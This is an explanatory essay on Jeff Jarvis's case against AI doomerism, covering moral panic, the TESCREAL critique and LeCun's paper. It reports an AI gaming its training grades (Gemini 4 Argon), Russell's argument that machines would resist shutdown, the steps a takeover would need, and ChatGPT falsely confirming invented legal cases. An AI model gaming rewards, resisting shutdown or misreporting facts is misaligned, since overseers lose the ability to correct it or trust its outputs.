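# Jeff Jarvis's blog BuzzMachine and its case against AI doomerism

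## What is BuzzMachine, and how did AI become its subject?

BuzzMachine is the blog of Jeff Jarvis, an American journalist and former journalism professor who has written there since 2001 about news, media, politics and technology. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Jarvis uses AI every day and recommends some of it to journalists. But he rejects the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, and he is harshest on the people inside the AI industry who make that claim. He argues that the press has reacted to the internet and AI with the same exaggerated alarm it once directed at comic books and television, and that the industry's predictions of catastrophe come from a set of ideologies he calls a cult.

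### Terms

When Jarvis writes about AI, he mostly means large language models, which developers train on text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. In *An opinionated glossary of AI*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni distinguishes ChatGPT, the app people open, from the large language model running inside it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Jarvis thinks the idea is nonsense and suggests "BS" as the abbreviation.

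Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose its future. Sociologists call public alarm about a supposed threat a "moral panic" when the alarm is out of proportion to the harm. Anyone who calls the fear of AI a moral panic is therefore judging the harm to be small, and needs a separate argument for that.

"Doomer" usually means someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) uses it only for AI insiders who say their own technology could doom humankind and conclude that they should control it. He wrote the post because he was annoyed that *Politico*, in a headline, had called the opponents of AI companies in the November 2026 midterm elections "AI doomers" and declared them the winners, when he considered the companies' side to be the doomers. He traces the doomers' beliefs to what the computer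 scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

### From television critic to advocate of the web

Jarvis started in 1972 as the only journalist on a local weekly in Illinois, and the *Chicago Tribune* hired him two years later while he was an undergraduate at Northwestern University. He later wrote a column for the *San Francisco Examiner* and became the first television critic at *People* magazine. In *The Whistleblower*, an interview with the magazine-history site Magazeum, he says a critic's only necessary qualification is to be a fan of the medium, who wants it to succeed and is "righteously angry when it doesn't." He writes about the internet with much the same attitude.

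While at *People*, Jarvis proposed *Entertainment Weekly*, which launched in February 1990 with him as managing editor. He left that June over what a company spokesman called creative differences. He reviewed television for *TV Guide* through the 1990s, was Sunday editor and associate publisher of the New York *Daily News*, and ran Advance.net, the online arm of the publisher Advance, until 2005. He had started BuzzMachine by then. *Jeff Jarvis*, his host page on the podcast network TWiT, lists the blog's subjects as media, technology and "life's irritations." His complaints about Dell Computer's customer support brought him national attention.

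In 2005 the City University of New York (CUNY) made Jarvis the first professor at its new journalism school. He had only a bachelor's degree, and in his farewell post he calls himself "a fake academic." He also writes that he resigned on his first day, after some of the faculty took offense at his suggestion that they learn the tools of online journalism, and that the dean talked him into staying. He went on to create three master's degrees and left the school in 2023.

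In his farewell post, Jarvis discloses that he helped raise about $53 million for the school's programs. Most of the named donors are foundations and philanthropists, but LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave seed money for one of the degrees, and the latest support for the center Jarvis directed came through a friend at Google. He says no technology company has ever paid him. Grants to a school are different from fees to a professor, and neither would make his arguments wrong, but the grants are relevant because Jarvis attributes hostile coverage of technology to publishers' commercial interests.

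Jarvis was known in those years as an advocate of the open web. *What Would Google Do?* (2009) urged companies to study Google's methods, and *Public Parts* (2011) defended living more publicly online. In *Slate* in November 2008, Ron Rosenbaum attacked Jarvis's credentials as a "web guru."

Jarvis came to AI by extending his argument about the internet. When he left CUNY, he had just submitted the manuscript of *The Web We Weave* (2024), which he described as a book about the internet and the media's moral panic over it, adding "and AI" at the end. He had spent the previous decade on the history of print, which led to *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) and to his habit of comparing each new technology with the printing press.

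### The lawyer and the invented cases

Jarvis's first well-known example of AI going wrong came from a federal court case. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, represented a man who said an airline's snack cart had injured his knee. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents on some technical points of treaty and bankruptcy law, and it made up more than half a dozen. His firm cited them in a brief. Opposing counsel could not find the cases, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, told the lawyers to produce them. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and the answer was yes. He then asked for the full texts, which ChatGPT also made up, and sent them to the court.

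Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to appear and explain why he should not punish them, and Jarvis attended the hearing. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, *The New York Times*, 2023) describes Schwartz grinning nervously at the start and slumped in his chair nearly two hours later. Schwartz told the judge that he "did not comprehend" that the chatbot could mislead him. His own counsel said the technology had lied to him.

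Jarvis retold the story in an essay for the German magazine *Stern*, which he also posted on BuzzMachine as "Gibberish from the machine," among his *Posts about artificial intelligence*. He rejects the lawyers' excuse, arguing that ChatGPT could not lie because it has no conception of truth. He blames the lawyers for ignoring warnings about the citations and never checking them, even on Google. He wrongly writes that Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 each. The order of June 22, 2023 imposed a single $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable.

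Jarvis also gives two different accounts of what language models are programmed to do. He says they are programmed only to predict the next most likely word, but two paragraphs later he explains ChatGPT's false assurance to Schwartz by saying that it is programmed to tell people what they want to hear. Prediction describes the first stage of training. The tendency to tell people what they want to hear more plausibly comes from the later stage, in which OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. "Only" was too strong even in 2023, and how much Jarvis can conclude from that claim matters a good deal when he turns from what chatbots get wrong to what AI could ever become.

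### What he would and would not use AI for

Jarvis concluded that editors should not have language models write the news. He allowed for well-proven exceptions, such as turning highly structured financial reports into basic stories, but wanted even those checked before release. CNET and G/O Media had recently run AI-written articles with factual errors, and the newspaper chain Gannett had just switched off a system whose sports reports called a football game "a close encounter of the athletic kind." Jarvis put much of the blame on publishers who set reporters quotas and think their job is to produce ever more content. He also advised Microsoft and Google not to connect language models to their search engines, but neither company took his advice.

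Jarvis is warm about many other uses of AI. He relies on Google's translation, maps and autocomplete. He tested NotebookLM, a Google tool that summarizes and organizes a writer's research and answers questions about it, and thought it could help reporters. His international students used language models to smooth out their English. He thinks the models could also help people who find writing intimidating tell their own stories. He would like more publishers to let readers search their archives by asking questions, as the Scandinavian media company Schibsted has tried with its gadget reviews.

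Most of this follows a rule that language models are fit for work where fluency matters but not for work where facts do. The rule is sensible for the ChatGPT of 2023, but Jarvis does not follow it strictly. He told the US Copyright Office that AI is "invaluable" for translating news, where a mistranslation is also a factual error. In most of the uses he approves of, a person can check the result. A writer using NotebookLM already has the documents it works from, and a student can reread her own essay.

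Jarvis generally holds users responsible for what they do with AI. He said on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, that the danger is in human failings and not in the technology: "we can be dangerous with it." But he also criticizes the industry. After a Senate hearing in January 2024, he wrote that AI companies had rushed their services to market without enough research into harm and had misled users about what the services could do. His example was Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who had got bogus citations from Google's chatbot Bard. In the same post, he says that responsibility generally lies with the person who uses a program's output without checking it, "as Cohen did." He does not say how to divide the blame between a careless user and a company that misled him.

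### Where he writes about AI, and when

Jarvis publishes on BuzzMachine and Medium, and talks about AI on two podcasts, Intelligent Machines and AI Inside. Intelligent Machines is a weekly TWiT show with Leo Laporte and Paris Martineau. Hachette Book Group's *Jeff Jarvis*, an older author biography, lists AI Inside alongside This Week in Google, the show that became Intelligent Machines. Jarvis still writes about his older interests. In 2026 he published *Hot Type*, a history of the Linotype typesetting machine. *A day in the life of the #BrokenTimes* (2026), posted ten days before the glossary, goes through the faults he found in *The New York Times* in a single day. He also criticizes the paper on social media almost daily.

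His main texts on AI run as follows.

- 2023: *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, a history of the age of print and its lessons for the internet.
- Around September 2023: "Copyright and AI and journalism," comments urging the US Copyright Office not to make AI companies license the text they train on.
- Later in 2023: "Gibberish from the machine," the *Stern* essay.
- January 9, 2024: *Journalism and AI* (2024), his written testimony for a Senate hearing the next day.
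- January 2024: "In the echo chamber," his account of that hearing.
- February 24, 2024: *Reflections in the 'woke' mirror*, on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.
- 2024: *The Web We Weave*, his book on moral panic over the internet.
- By May 2026: "Rethinking intelligence," in praise of a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three co-authors, who reject AGI as a goal and want specialized systems.
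- By May 2026: the announcement of a book series on AI with Jarvis as its editor.
- November 9, 2026: the glossary, his attack on the language of AI's leaders.

In 2023, Jarvis wrote about ChatGPT and copyright as a journalism professor, focusing on how AI affects news and what publishers may demand for their work. By the time he wrote the glossary, his subject was the philosophy of the people who run AI companies, and he discussed newsrooms mainly as places where reporters fall for that philosophy.

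The book series, *Intelligence: AI and Humanity*, is separate from both quarrels. Haaris Naqvi, an editor at Bloomsbury Academic who had worked on three of Jarvis's books, had the idea and asked him to edit it. They plan three to five books a year for scholars and general readers, none of them about AI as technology. In one of the first three, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the organization Humane Intelligence and works on the ethics of algorithms, will ask what intelligence is. In another, Charlton McIlwain, a professor of media at New York University, will examine whether and how Black Americans could use AI to overcome years of white technological oppression. The other is a warning about AI, though not about extinction. In it, Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of AI and English at the University of Virginia, warns of a coming "Textpocalypse" that will permanently change people's relationship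 with text.

Jarvis's reason for the series is that scholars in the humanities and social sciences have had little say in how society thinks about technology. He made the same complaint about the internet when he left CUNY, comparing the internet with the first half-century of print, when technologists were also in charge.

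## Why does Jarvis dismiss the fear that AI could destroy humanity?

Jarvis has a historical reason and a technical one. He thinks people have exaggerated the dangers of new media since the printing press and are now doing it again. He also doubts that anyone can build the machine people fear, a general intelligence that its makers cannot control. (He thinks a self-serving ideology leads industry insiders to give their warnings, but a warning can be self-serving and still be true.)

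In *A few unpopular opinions about AI* (2023), Jarvis mentions extinction only in a joke about copyright. He wants a wholesale reconsideration of copyright, and puts the odds of getting one at "about as high as the odds that AI will destroy mankind." His serious worry in the post is that companies will misuse language models until the public stops trusting AI altogether. He expects worse news, customer service and education along the way, as well as threats to jobs and the environment.

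### The lesson he takes from print

Jarvis's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* treats the age of print as an interval that began with Gutenberg and is now ending. Before print, people judged news by who told it to them, and an innkeeper who talked to every traveler had a reputation for truthfulness to protect. Editors and publishers later took over vouching for information. Jarvis thinks they cannot cope with the amount of speech online, so people will have to rely on personal trust again, at least until someone invents new institutions. He studies how society adapted to print for hints about how to handle the current change.

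Jarvis is struck by how long print took to develop. Gutenberg printed his Bible in about 1454, and for fifty years printers mostly imitated scribes. Books with title pages and page numbers date from around 1500. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived within a few years of 1600, by which time the press itself had become boring. Copyright, which Jarvis considers print's first business model, came in 1710, and steam presses only in the 1800s. In "Gibberish from the machine," written when the commercial web browser was about three decades old, Jarvis said it was "only 1480 in Gutenberg years."

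In 1470, when printing was still new, the Latin scholar Niccolò Perotti was so angry about a shoddy edition of Pliny (Jarvis calls it a translation) that he wanted the Pope to appoint a censor to check every text before printing. Jarvis reads this as a premature request for editors and publishers. He would like people to build their equivalent for the internet, institutions that find and support good work. After the 2016 election he raised a lot of money for projects on disinformation, and he now thinks that he, like others, was wrong to concentrate only on the bad material.

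Jarvis's comparison of AI with print has a serious gap as an argument about extinction. If nobody in 1480 could foresee what print would do, then nobody in 2023, including Jarvis, could foresee what AI would do. The comparison is therefore a reason to distrust confident dismissals of doom as well as confident predictions of it.

In his World Economic Forum interview, Jarvis concedes that his argument is probably "most vulnerable" on speed, because people tell him that AI is moving far faster than print did. He replies that the change is slow and has barely begun. He says nobody knows how far it will go, which he calls the scary part, but he thinks there is time to adapt. Society "figured out print eventually," he says, after the Thirty Years' War and some peasant wars. That war killed millions of people. Whatever print's share of the blame, Europe recovered, whereas humanity could not recover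 from extinction.

The same difficulty affects a 1998 RAND paper he cites. In it, James Dewar concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind, and that it is better to reach a technology's unintended consequences quickly and deal with them. That advice is sensible only if people survive those consequences.

### Why he thinks journalists panic

Jarvis attributes the press's alarm about AI mainly to money and status. He says publishers believe that Google and Facebook stole their audiences and advertising, "as if God granted publishers those assets in perpetuity." Writers have a more personal grievance, because they think of themselves as special for writing well and a machine now produces credible prose in seconds. Newspapers reacted similarly to radio, trying to keep it out of the news business when it began to compete with them.

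Jarvis also includes panics over movies, rock lyrics and video games in the line he traces up to AI. According to the Kirkus review of *The Web We Weave*, he also accuses politicians, dissenting technologists and academic doomsayers of spreading the latest panic. He explains it by what psychologists call the third-person effect, in which people assume that propaganda works on everyone except themselves. He believes people brought their hatreds to the internet rather than learning them there. *The Internet's Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn't Escape All Blame* (Christianity Today, 2024) objects that tools also shape the people who use them. That seems right, and it is compatible with much of what Jarvis says about exaggeration.

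Commercial rivalry could well explain hostile coverage of Google, but it explains the fear of extinction much less well, because that fear did not start in newsrooms. Computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs signed the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Jarvis lists what panicking journalists say about the internet, phones and AI, he mentions stupidity, addiction, lost jobs and the end of democracy, but not extinction.

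In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2023) applies the panic argument directly to extinction. She argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses frightening talk as marketing, because a product that might end the world must be powerful, and that others make a career of the fear. Her better point is that they offer scenarios instead of evidence. But she also quotes the skeptic Michael Shermer, who told the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that lightning, deer and peanut allergies are all more likely to kill him than AI is. Shermer's comparison relies on how people have died so far, which would also have made nuclear weapons seem harmless in July 1945, before they had been used in war.

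### Does the fear of AI fit the definition of a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of the British alarm over two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave five criteria for recognizing one: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that opinion, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think development is too slow. Some may hold it because of jobs or electricity bills, but many Americans also worry about human survival. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten it, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

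Two of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic, hostility and consensus, fit the fear of AI less well. They expected the public to turn on a group that looks weak and disorganized, like the mods and rockers. AI companies are among the richest organizations in the world, and some of their own leaders have helped raise the alarm, which comic-book publishers did not do during the panic over comics. As for consensus, many people are worried, but experts disagree about whether the threat is real.

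One criterion for a panic is volatility, meaning that it flares up and fades. The extinction statement is more than three years old and polls still show widespread fear of AI, so by this criterion the fear does not look much like a panic, at least so far.

That leaves disproportion, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered essential and which is the point in dispute. Sociologists usually study cases where the harm can be counted. They can compare the number of children abducted by strangers with the number of parents who fear it. They can't do this for extinction, because there would be no deaths from it today whether AI is harmless or will kill everyone in 2040. Whether 73% is too many people to be concerned depends on the probability of catastrophe. The public's concern is reasonable if that probability is one in a hundred, but Jarvis is right if it is one in a billion.

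Critics of AI panic often try to settle the matter by listing earlier alarms. Larry Magid (2024) gives a good list in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*: Socrates thought writing would weaken memory, Genoese scribes petitioned against the press in 1474, and Victorians feared that telephones caused deafness and that trains drove passengers mad. Magid compares these alarms with the extinction statement. He accepts that AI has risks, but reasonably worries that people who fixate on unlikely dangers neglect likely ones.

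But a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved true. An essay published by Nieman Lab, a website about journalism, starts with one of these. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real and potentially catastrophic, and for decades journalists failed to treat the subject with the urgency it deserved. The writer fears that they are making the same mistake with AGI. One correct warning about the climate does not make the warnings about AI correct. To learn from past warnings, we would need to consider all of them, right and wrong, and have some way of deciding which resemble the warnings about AI. Even then, the record could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

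Some of the false alarms are not clearly false, either. Magid includes the Y2K bug, which many people expected to crash computers on January 1, 2000, and recalls hearing at Hewlett-Packard's headquarters that nothing horrible had happened. But programmers had spent years fixing the code. People still argue about how much trouble those fixes prevented, but because of them, the lack of a disaster is poor evidence that the worry was unnecessary.

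If AI is a medium, as Jarvis usually treats it, it is natural to compare it to comic books, television and rock lyrics, which can only do harm through the people who read, watch or listen to them. The people who fear extinction are thinking of a system that acts on its own, so for them the history of media is mostly irrelevant.

### The fake-news figure

Jarvis offers one measurement to show that an alarm was exaggerated. In telling journalists to calm down, he correctly reports a finding that no age group in the US spent more than 0.2% of its media time on fake news. The study, *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), combined national panels of television, desktop and mobile use from January 2016 to December 2018.

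Americans in the study spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, and only 14% of that on news. They spent 0.15% of their media time, or roughly 40 seconds a day, on fake news. The researchers defined fake news as anything on 98 websites that academics, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan. This definition is broad enough to include everything on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, but it leaves out false stories in reputable outlets and social media rumors that don't link to a site.

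Allen and colleagues measured how much time people spent on fake news, not how much it influenced them. They warn that fake news could still matter, because it could affect people more per minute than ordinary news does, or do great damage among a few. About 2% of the desktop panel read more fake news than mainstream news. Still, the figures give Jarvis decent support for his claim that the alarm after 2016 exaggerated how much fake news people saw.

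The data cannot support much about AI, because they end almost four years before the release of ChatGPT. A false answer from a chatbot would not have counted either, because it would not have appeared on any of the 98 sites. Jarvis extends the argument in *A few unpopular opinions about AI* by asking why more misinformation should make a difference when there is already plenty. It may not, but that is a guess about future persuasion, and none of this argument bears on extinction. To dismiss the fear of extinction, he needs a reason to think AI cannot become dangerous enough to cause it.

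### The parlor trick and the plug

Jarvis writes in *Artificial General Bullshit* (November 2023) that he knew he was in the right place at an AI conference when someone brought up AGI and others quickly dismissed it. He adds that large language models "might prove to be a parlor trick." He still considers a machine that imitates human language "fundamentally unsafe," just as print was, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with it. Those who fear AI also think no safeguard is foolproof, but they disagree with him about how much the machine will be able to do when the safeguards fail.

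By 2026, Jarvis had found a more developed argument in a paper by Yann LeCun and three co-authors, which he says in "Rethinking intelligence" perfectly expresses his complaints about AGI. He considers LeCun's view more mature than that of the "AI boys" who expect to build a god they cannot contain. As Jarvis describes it, LeCun holds that intelligent machines are still machines "with plugs to pull."

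Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, first argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and planning, and left them bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, because an ordinary computer program beats him easily. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk reply that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of either, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

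The paper then argues that full generality is unattainable for machines too. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem. In its usual form, the theorem states that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method gains on some problems only by losing on others. The paper also argues that a system dividing a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, no energy for any one task. Specialized systems should therefore do better, as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did by concentrating on one task.

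This reasoning counts against a machine that can do everything, but the fear of AI doesn't depend on its solving every computable problem. Beating people at planning, persuasion, programming and biology would be enough, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

The paper proposes that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. It proposes measuring this by how fast the AI picks up new skills. This goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI. Jarvis has mistaken a disagreement about what to call the goal and how to reach it for a disagreement about how powerful AI will become.

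Jarvis added the point about plugs himself. He credits LeCun with the belief that specialization will let builders keep a system safe by limiting what it can do. LeCun may well believe this, but the paper contains no argument about safety or shutdown, and it makes the idea harder to defend. AlphaFold is easy to contain because it can only do one thing, but the paper's goal is a machine that quickly learns whatever it needs.

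Pulling the plug is a real safeguard as long as operators notice that something is wrong, are willing to act and control every copy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. His claim rests on reasoning rather than observation, but "machines have plugs" does not answer it, because that reply assumes a capable system would not stop people from switching it off, which is the point in dispute.

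### What the results of 2026 change

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart in a plane with a given number of points, and thought the count could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

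Jarvis wrote only that language models "might" prove to be a parlor trick, but a parlor trick could not have settled an eighty-year-old problem. The result also counts against a claim in the paper he admires, by Goldfeder and colleagues, that the errors of models that write one piece of text after another grow exponentially with length. They draw on a formula from LeCun's lectures, in which an answer of *n* steps with a chance *e* of error at each step is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If the chance of error is one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand steps would be right 37% of the time, and one of five thousand steps less than 1%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one. A long proof leaves little room for uncorrected mistakes, so systems that can produce one evidently have some way to keep errors from accumulating.

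The disproof is not evidence against specialization or evidence of danger. Mathematics is unusual because others can check the answer, and a model can be brilliant at geometry without wanting anything or being able to run a company, let alone overthrow a government.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google disclosed something closer to what people fear. In rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading, going after the score instead of the task the score stood for. That fits badly with Jarvis's view that the danger is in people and not in the technology, because no user had asked for anything bad. One can still call it a human failing, since humans designed the grading, but that failing then includes not knowing how to make a machine do what its makers want, which is what many AI-safety researchers worry about.

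Gaming a grade is far from causing extinction. The behavior was rare, and Google caught it. The same model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to keep pursuing a harmful aim outside training, hide it from people who were looking, obtain money or equipment, survive attempts to stop it, and find a way to kill people everywhere. Gaming a grade makes the first of these steps more believable but has little bearing on the rest.

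### Does danger require general intelligence?

Jarvis treats the case against AGI as a case against catastrophe, but ruling out AGI would not rule out catastrophe. According to the paper he praises, AI need not be general to be groundbreaking and powerful, and specialized systems should be combined into larger ones when a task calls for it. Systems that specialize in planning, programming and persuasion could together do most of what people fear from a single general AI.

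Jarvis could more easily defend a smaller claim, that a world using only narrow tools like AlphaFold would have little reason to fear the kind of AI takeover doomers describe, because a takeover needs many different abilities. That is a good argument for building narrow tools, but it doesn't show that companies will build only those. Narrow tools can also be dangerous, since someone might use a system limited to biology to design a pathogen. The pathogen probably wouldn't cause extinction, because killing everyone is very hard, but it would already be out of the lab by the time anyone thought to shut the system down.

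## Why does he call AI's leaders a cult, and does the charge hold?

Jarvis calls AI's leaders a cult because he thinks they share a philosophy in which future people, most of whom would live inside computers, matter more than anyone alive today. This account comes largely from *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an article by Gebru and Torres published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They begin by arguing that engineers can test a system that has a definite job, but can't properly test the safety of an "AGI" whose purpose nobody has defined. They wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build one anyway.

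*The TESCREAL Bundle* traces much of the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, explains that the paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people. The second relies on genetic technology and parents' choices. Transhumanism links eugenics to AI because its followers want technology to produce beings superior to humans, and many expect AGI to do it. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading British eugenicist.

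The seven ideologies in the acronym are these.

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely or gaining new senses.
- Extropianism: an early libertarian form of transhumanism, which the philosopher Max More founded in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism: superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon and transform everything.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, a hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
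- Rationalism: a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better and hold truer beliefs.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can.
- Longtermism: effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The nonprofit Globaia notes in its simplified guide to the article that people associated with one of these ideologies may not hold all the views.

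### The glossary

Jarvis drops that caution in his November 2026 glossary, where he contrasts what most people mean by a word with what he thinks the "AI cultists" mean by it.

| Word | Most people's meaning, according to Jarvis | The insiders' meaning, according to Jarvis |
|---|---|---|
| Future | Next month, the next election, maybe the next generation | The time of 10^54 people yet to come |
| Human | Us | People who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds |
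| Environment | Earth | The universe, which they plan to colonize |
| Altruism | Unselfish help for others | Putting society's wealth into superintelligent AI, and having more of that wealth themselves |
| Doom | The end of everyone | Machines so powerful that they could destroy humankind |

Jarvis says "safety" also means something different to insiders, and that they intend the confusion. But "doom" means nearly the same thing to insiders as to everyone else. In both senses everybody dies, though insiders have a particular cause in mind. Jarvis is also wrong about Rationalism, which he describes as a philosophy about future humans who will think like algorithms. Rationalists mainly try to correct the reasoning of people who exist now, starting with themselves.

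Jarvis argues, roughly, that AI's leaders are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, and that people who reason this way end up ranking some lives above others. Once they count future people, he reasons, there are so many that present suffering barely affects the total. The people building the technology that this future depends on can then claim that they deserve control of it and more of society's money.

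### Amodei's ten thousand dollars

Jarvis's evidence for the ranking of lives is a donation by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In 2010 Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton, told readers of the charity evaluator GiveWell how he had decided where to give $10,000, in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*. He had narrowed the choice to VillageReach, which improved the delivery of children's vaccines, and Stop TB, which funded tuberculosis treatment, mainly for adults. GiveWell estimated that preventing a death cost about $545 through VillageReach and $150 to $750 through Stop TB, figures Amodei considered comparable. But he thought an adult's death was two or three times as bad as an infant's, because adults have deeper experiences and deeper connections with other people. Stop TB was therefore two or three times as cost-effective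 in his view.

Jarvis quotes the comparison from a *New York Times* profile and concludes that Amodei "thinks he can judge which humans are more valuable." The quoted passage ends before Amodei's decision to give all the money to VillageReach, the children's charity. He chose it because fewer things could go wrong between a donation and a vaccinated child, and because he wanted to reward a small organization for careful work. He hoped to save about 20 children.

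But Amodei did rank the lives, and he admitted that the ranking was subjective and that others might disagree, as some commenters did. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended him in the comments by citing a 1985 Institute of Medicine committee, which judged a death at age 20 about twice as great a loss as an infant's. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, pointed out that a child who survives will live through the same years as the adult and some extra ones. Anyone with a limited health budget has to compare deaths at different ages, whether or not they are a longtermist.

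Jarvis calls such thinking the bridge to eugenics. But eugenicists ranked people by supposedly hereditary traits to decide who should have children, while Amodei was comparing stages of life, and every adult has been an infant. Amodei's reason is more troubling than his conclusion, because if deeper experience makes a life more valuable, someone could use the same test against adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Amodei didn't suggest that, but it is a fairer objection than Jarvis's.

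### How many people is 10^54?

The number comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he offers 10^54 as a lower bound on the years of life that simulated human minds could experience if civilization spread through the reachable universe. It is a count of years, so at a century per life it becomes

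10^54 life-years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^52 lives.

Bostrom gives the second figure himself, so Jarvis's number is too high by a factor of 100. Jarvis is right that these would not be people like us. Bostrom's estimate for biological humans is 10^34 life-years, or 10^32 lives.

The error makes little difference to Jarvis's point, since both numbers are far larger than the eight billion people alive today. Bostrom's argument doesn't need simulated minds or space travel. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there will be 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth 100 million lives on average, so by this arithmetic a donor should prefer that cut to saving fifty million people now.

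Jarvis says that in this ideology even plague or the Holocaust matters little compared with the happiness of future beings. That is harsh, but Bostrom's own writing gives some grounds for it. In a 2002 paper he described the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars and the Black Death, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life," though he granted that they were tragic for the people affected. William MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* Jarvis calls a textbook for longtermism, defends a weaker claim, that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. Someone can believe that and still think the present matters a great deal.

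The best reply to the whole approach is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan argues that hardly anyone acts on calculations like Bostrom's. Philosophers in these circles treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes and look for ways out of them. Others talk of "getting off the crazy train" before the reasoning leads to genocide. Big funders such as Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, support charities for people alive today as well as work on the far future, which is hard to reconcile with Jarvis's claim that effective altruists "throw out the mosquito nets."

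Brennan goes too far in saying that Torres and the longtermists disagree only about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand. According to Brennan, people who aren't longtermists should perhaps respond to that estimate by giving climate change a bit more priority, while longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Both groups are responding to the same facts, so the difference must come from their philosophy.

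The philosophy matters much less for AI if the risk is substantial. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting people not yet born.

### From large numbers to wealth and power

Jarvis calls effective altruists "greedy money-grubbers" with a gospel of wealth. He has one very good example in Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster who promoted effective altruism. The movement did encourage some people to take highly paid jobs and donate the money, and a person who believes his wealth will save the world can use that belief to justify almost anything. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that the careers group 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Amodei says that he and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They may not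 keep the pledge, but it is some evidence against the charge of greed.

The claim about control is stronger. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who worry about safety at the front of the field. Every competitor can make the same argument, and together they go faster. Jarvis is right to distrust an argument that justifies its author in building the AI. But the argument only requires believing that rivals won't stop, not that 10^52 future lives are at stake, so refuting longtermism would not refute it.

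### The institute and the email

Jarvis writes that Bostrom "was ousted with his Future of Humanity Institute" when racist emails from his past came to light. The scandal was about one email, which Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. In it, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023, after learning that someone was likely to publicize the email.

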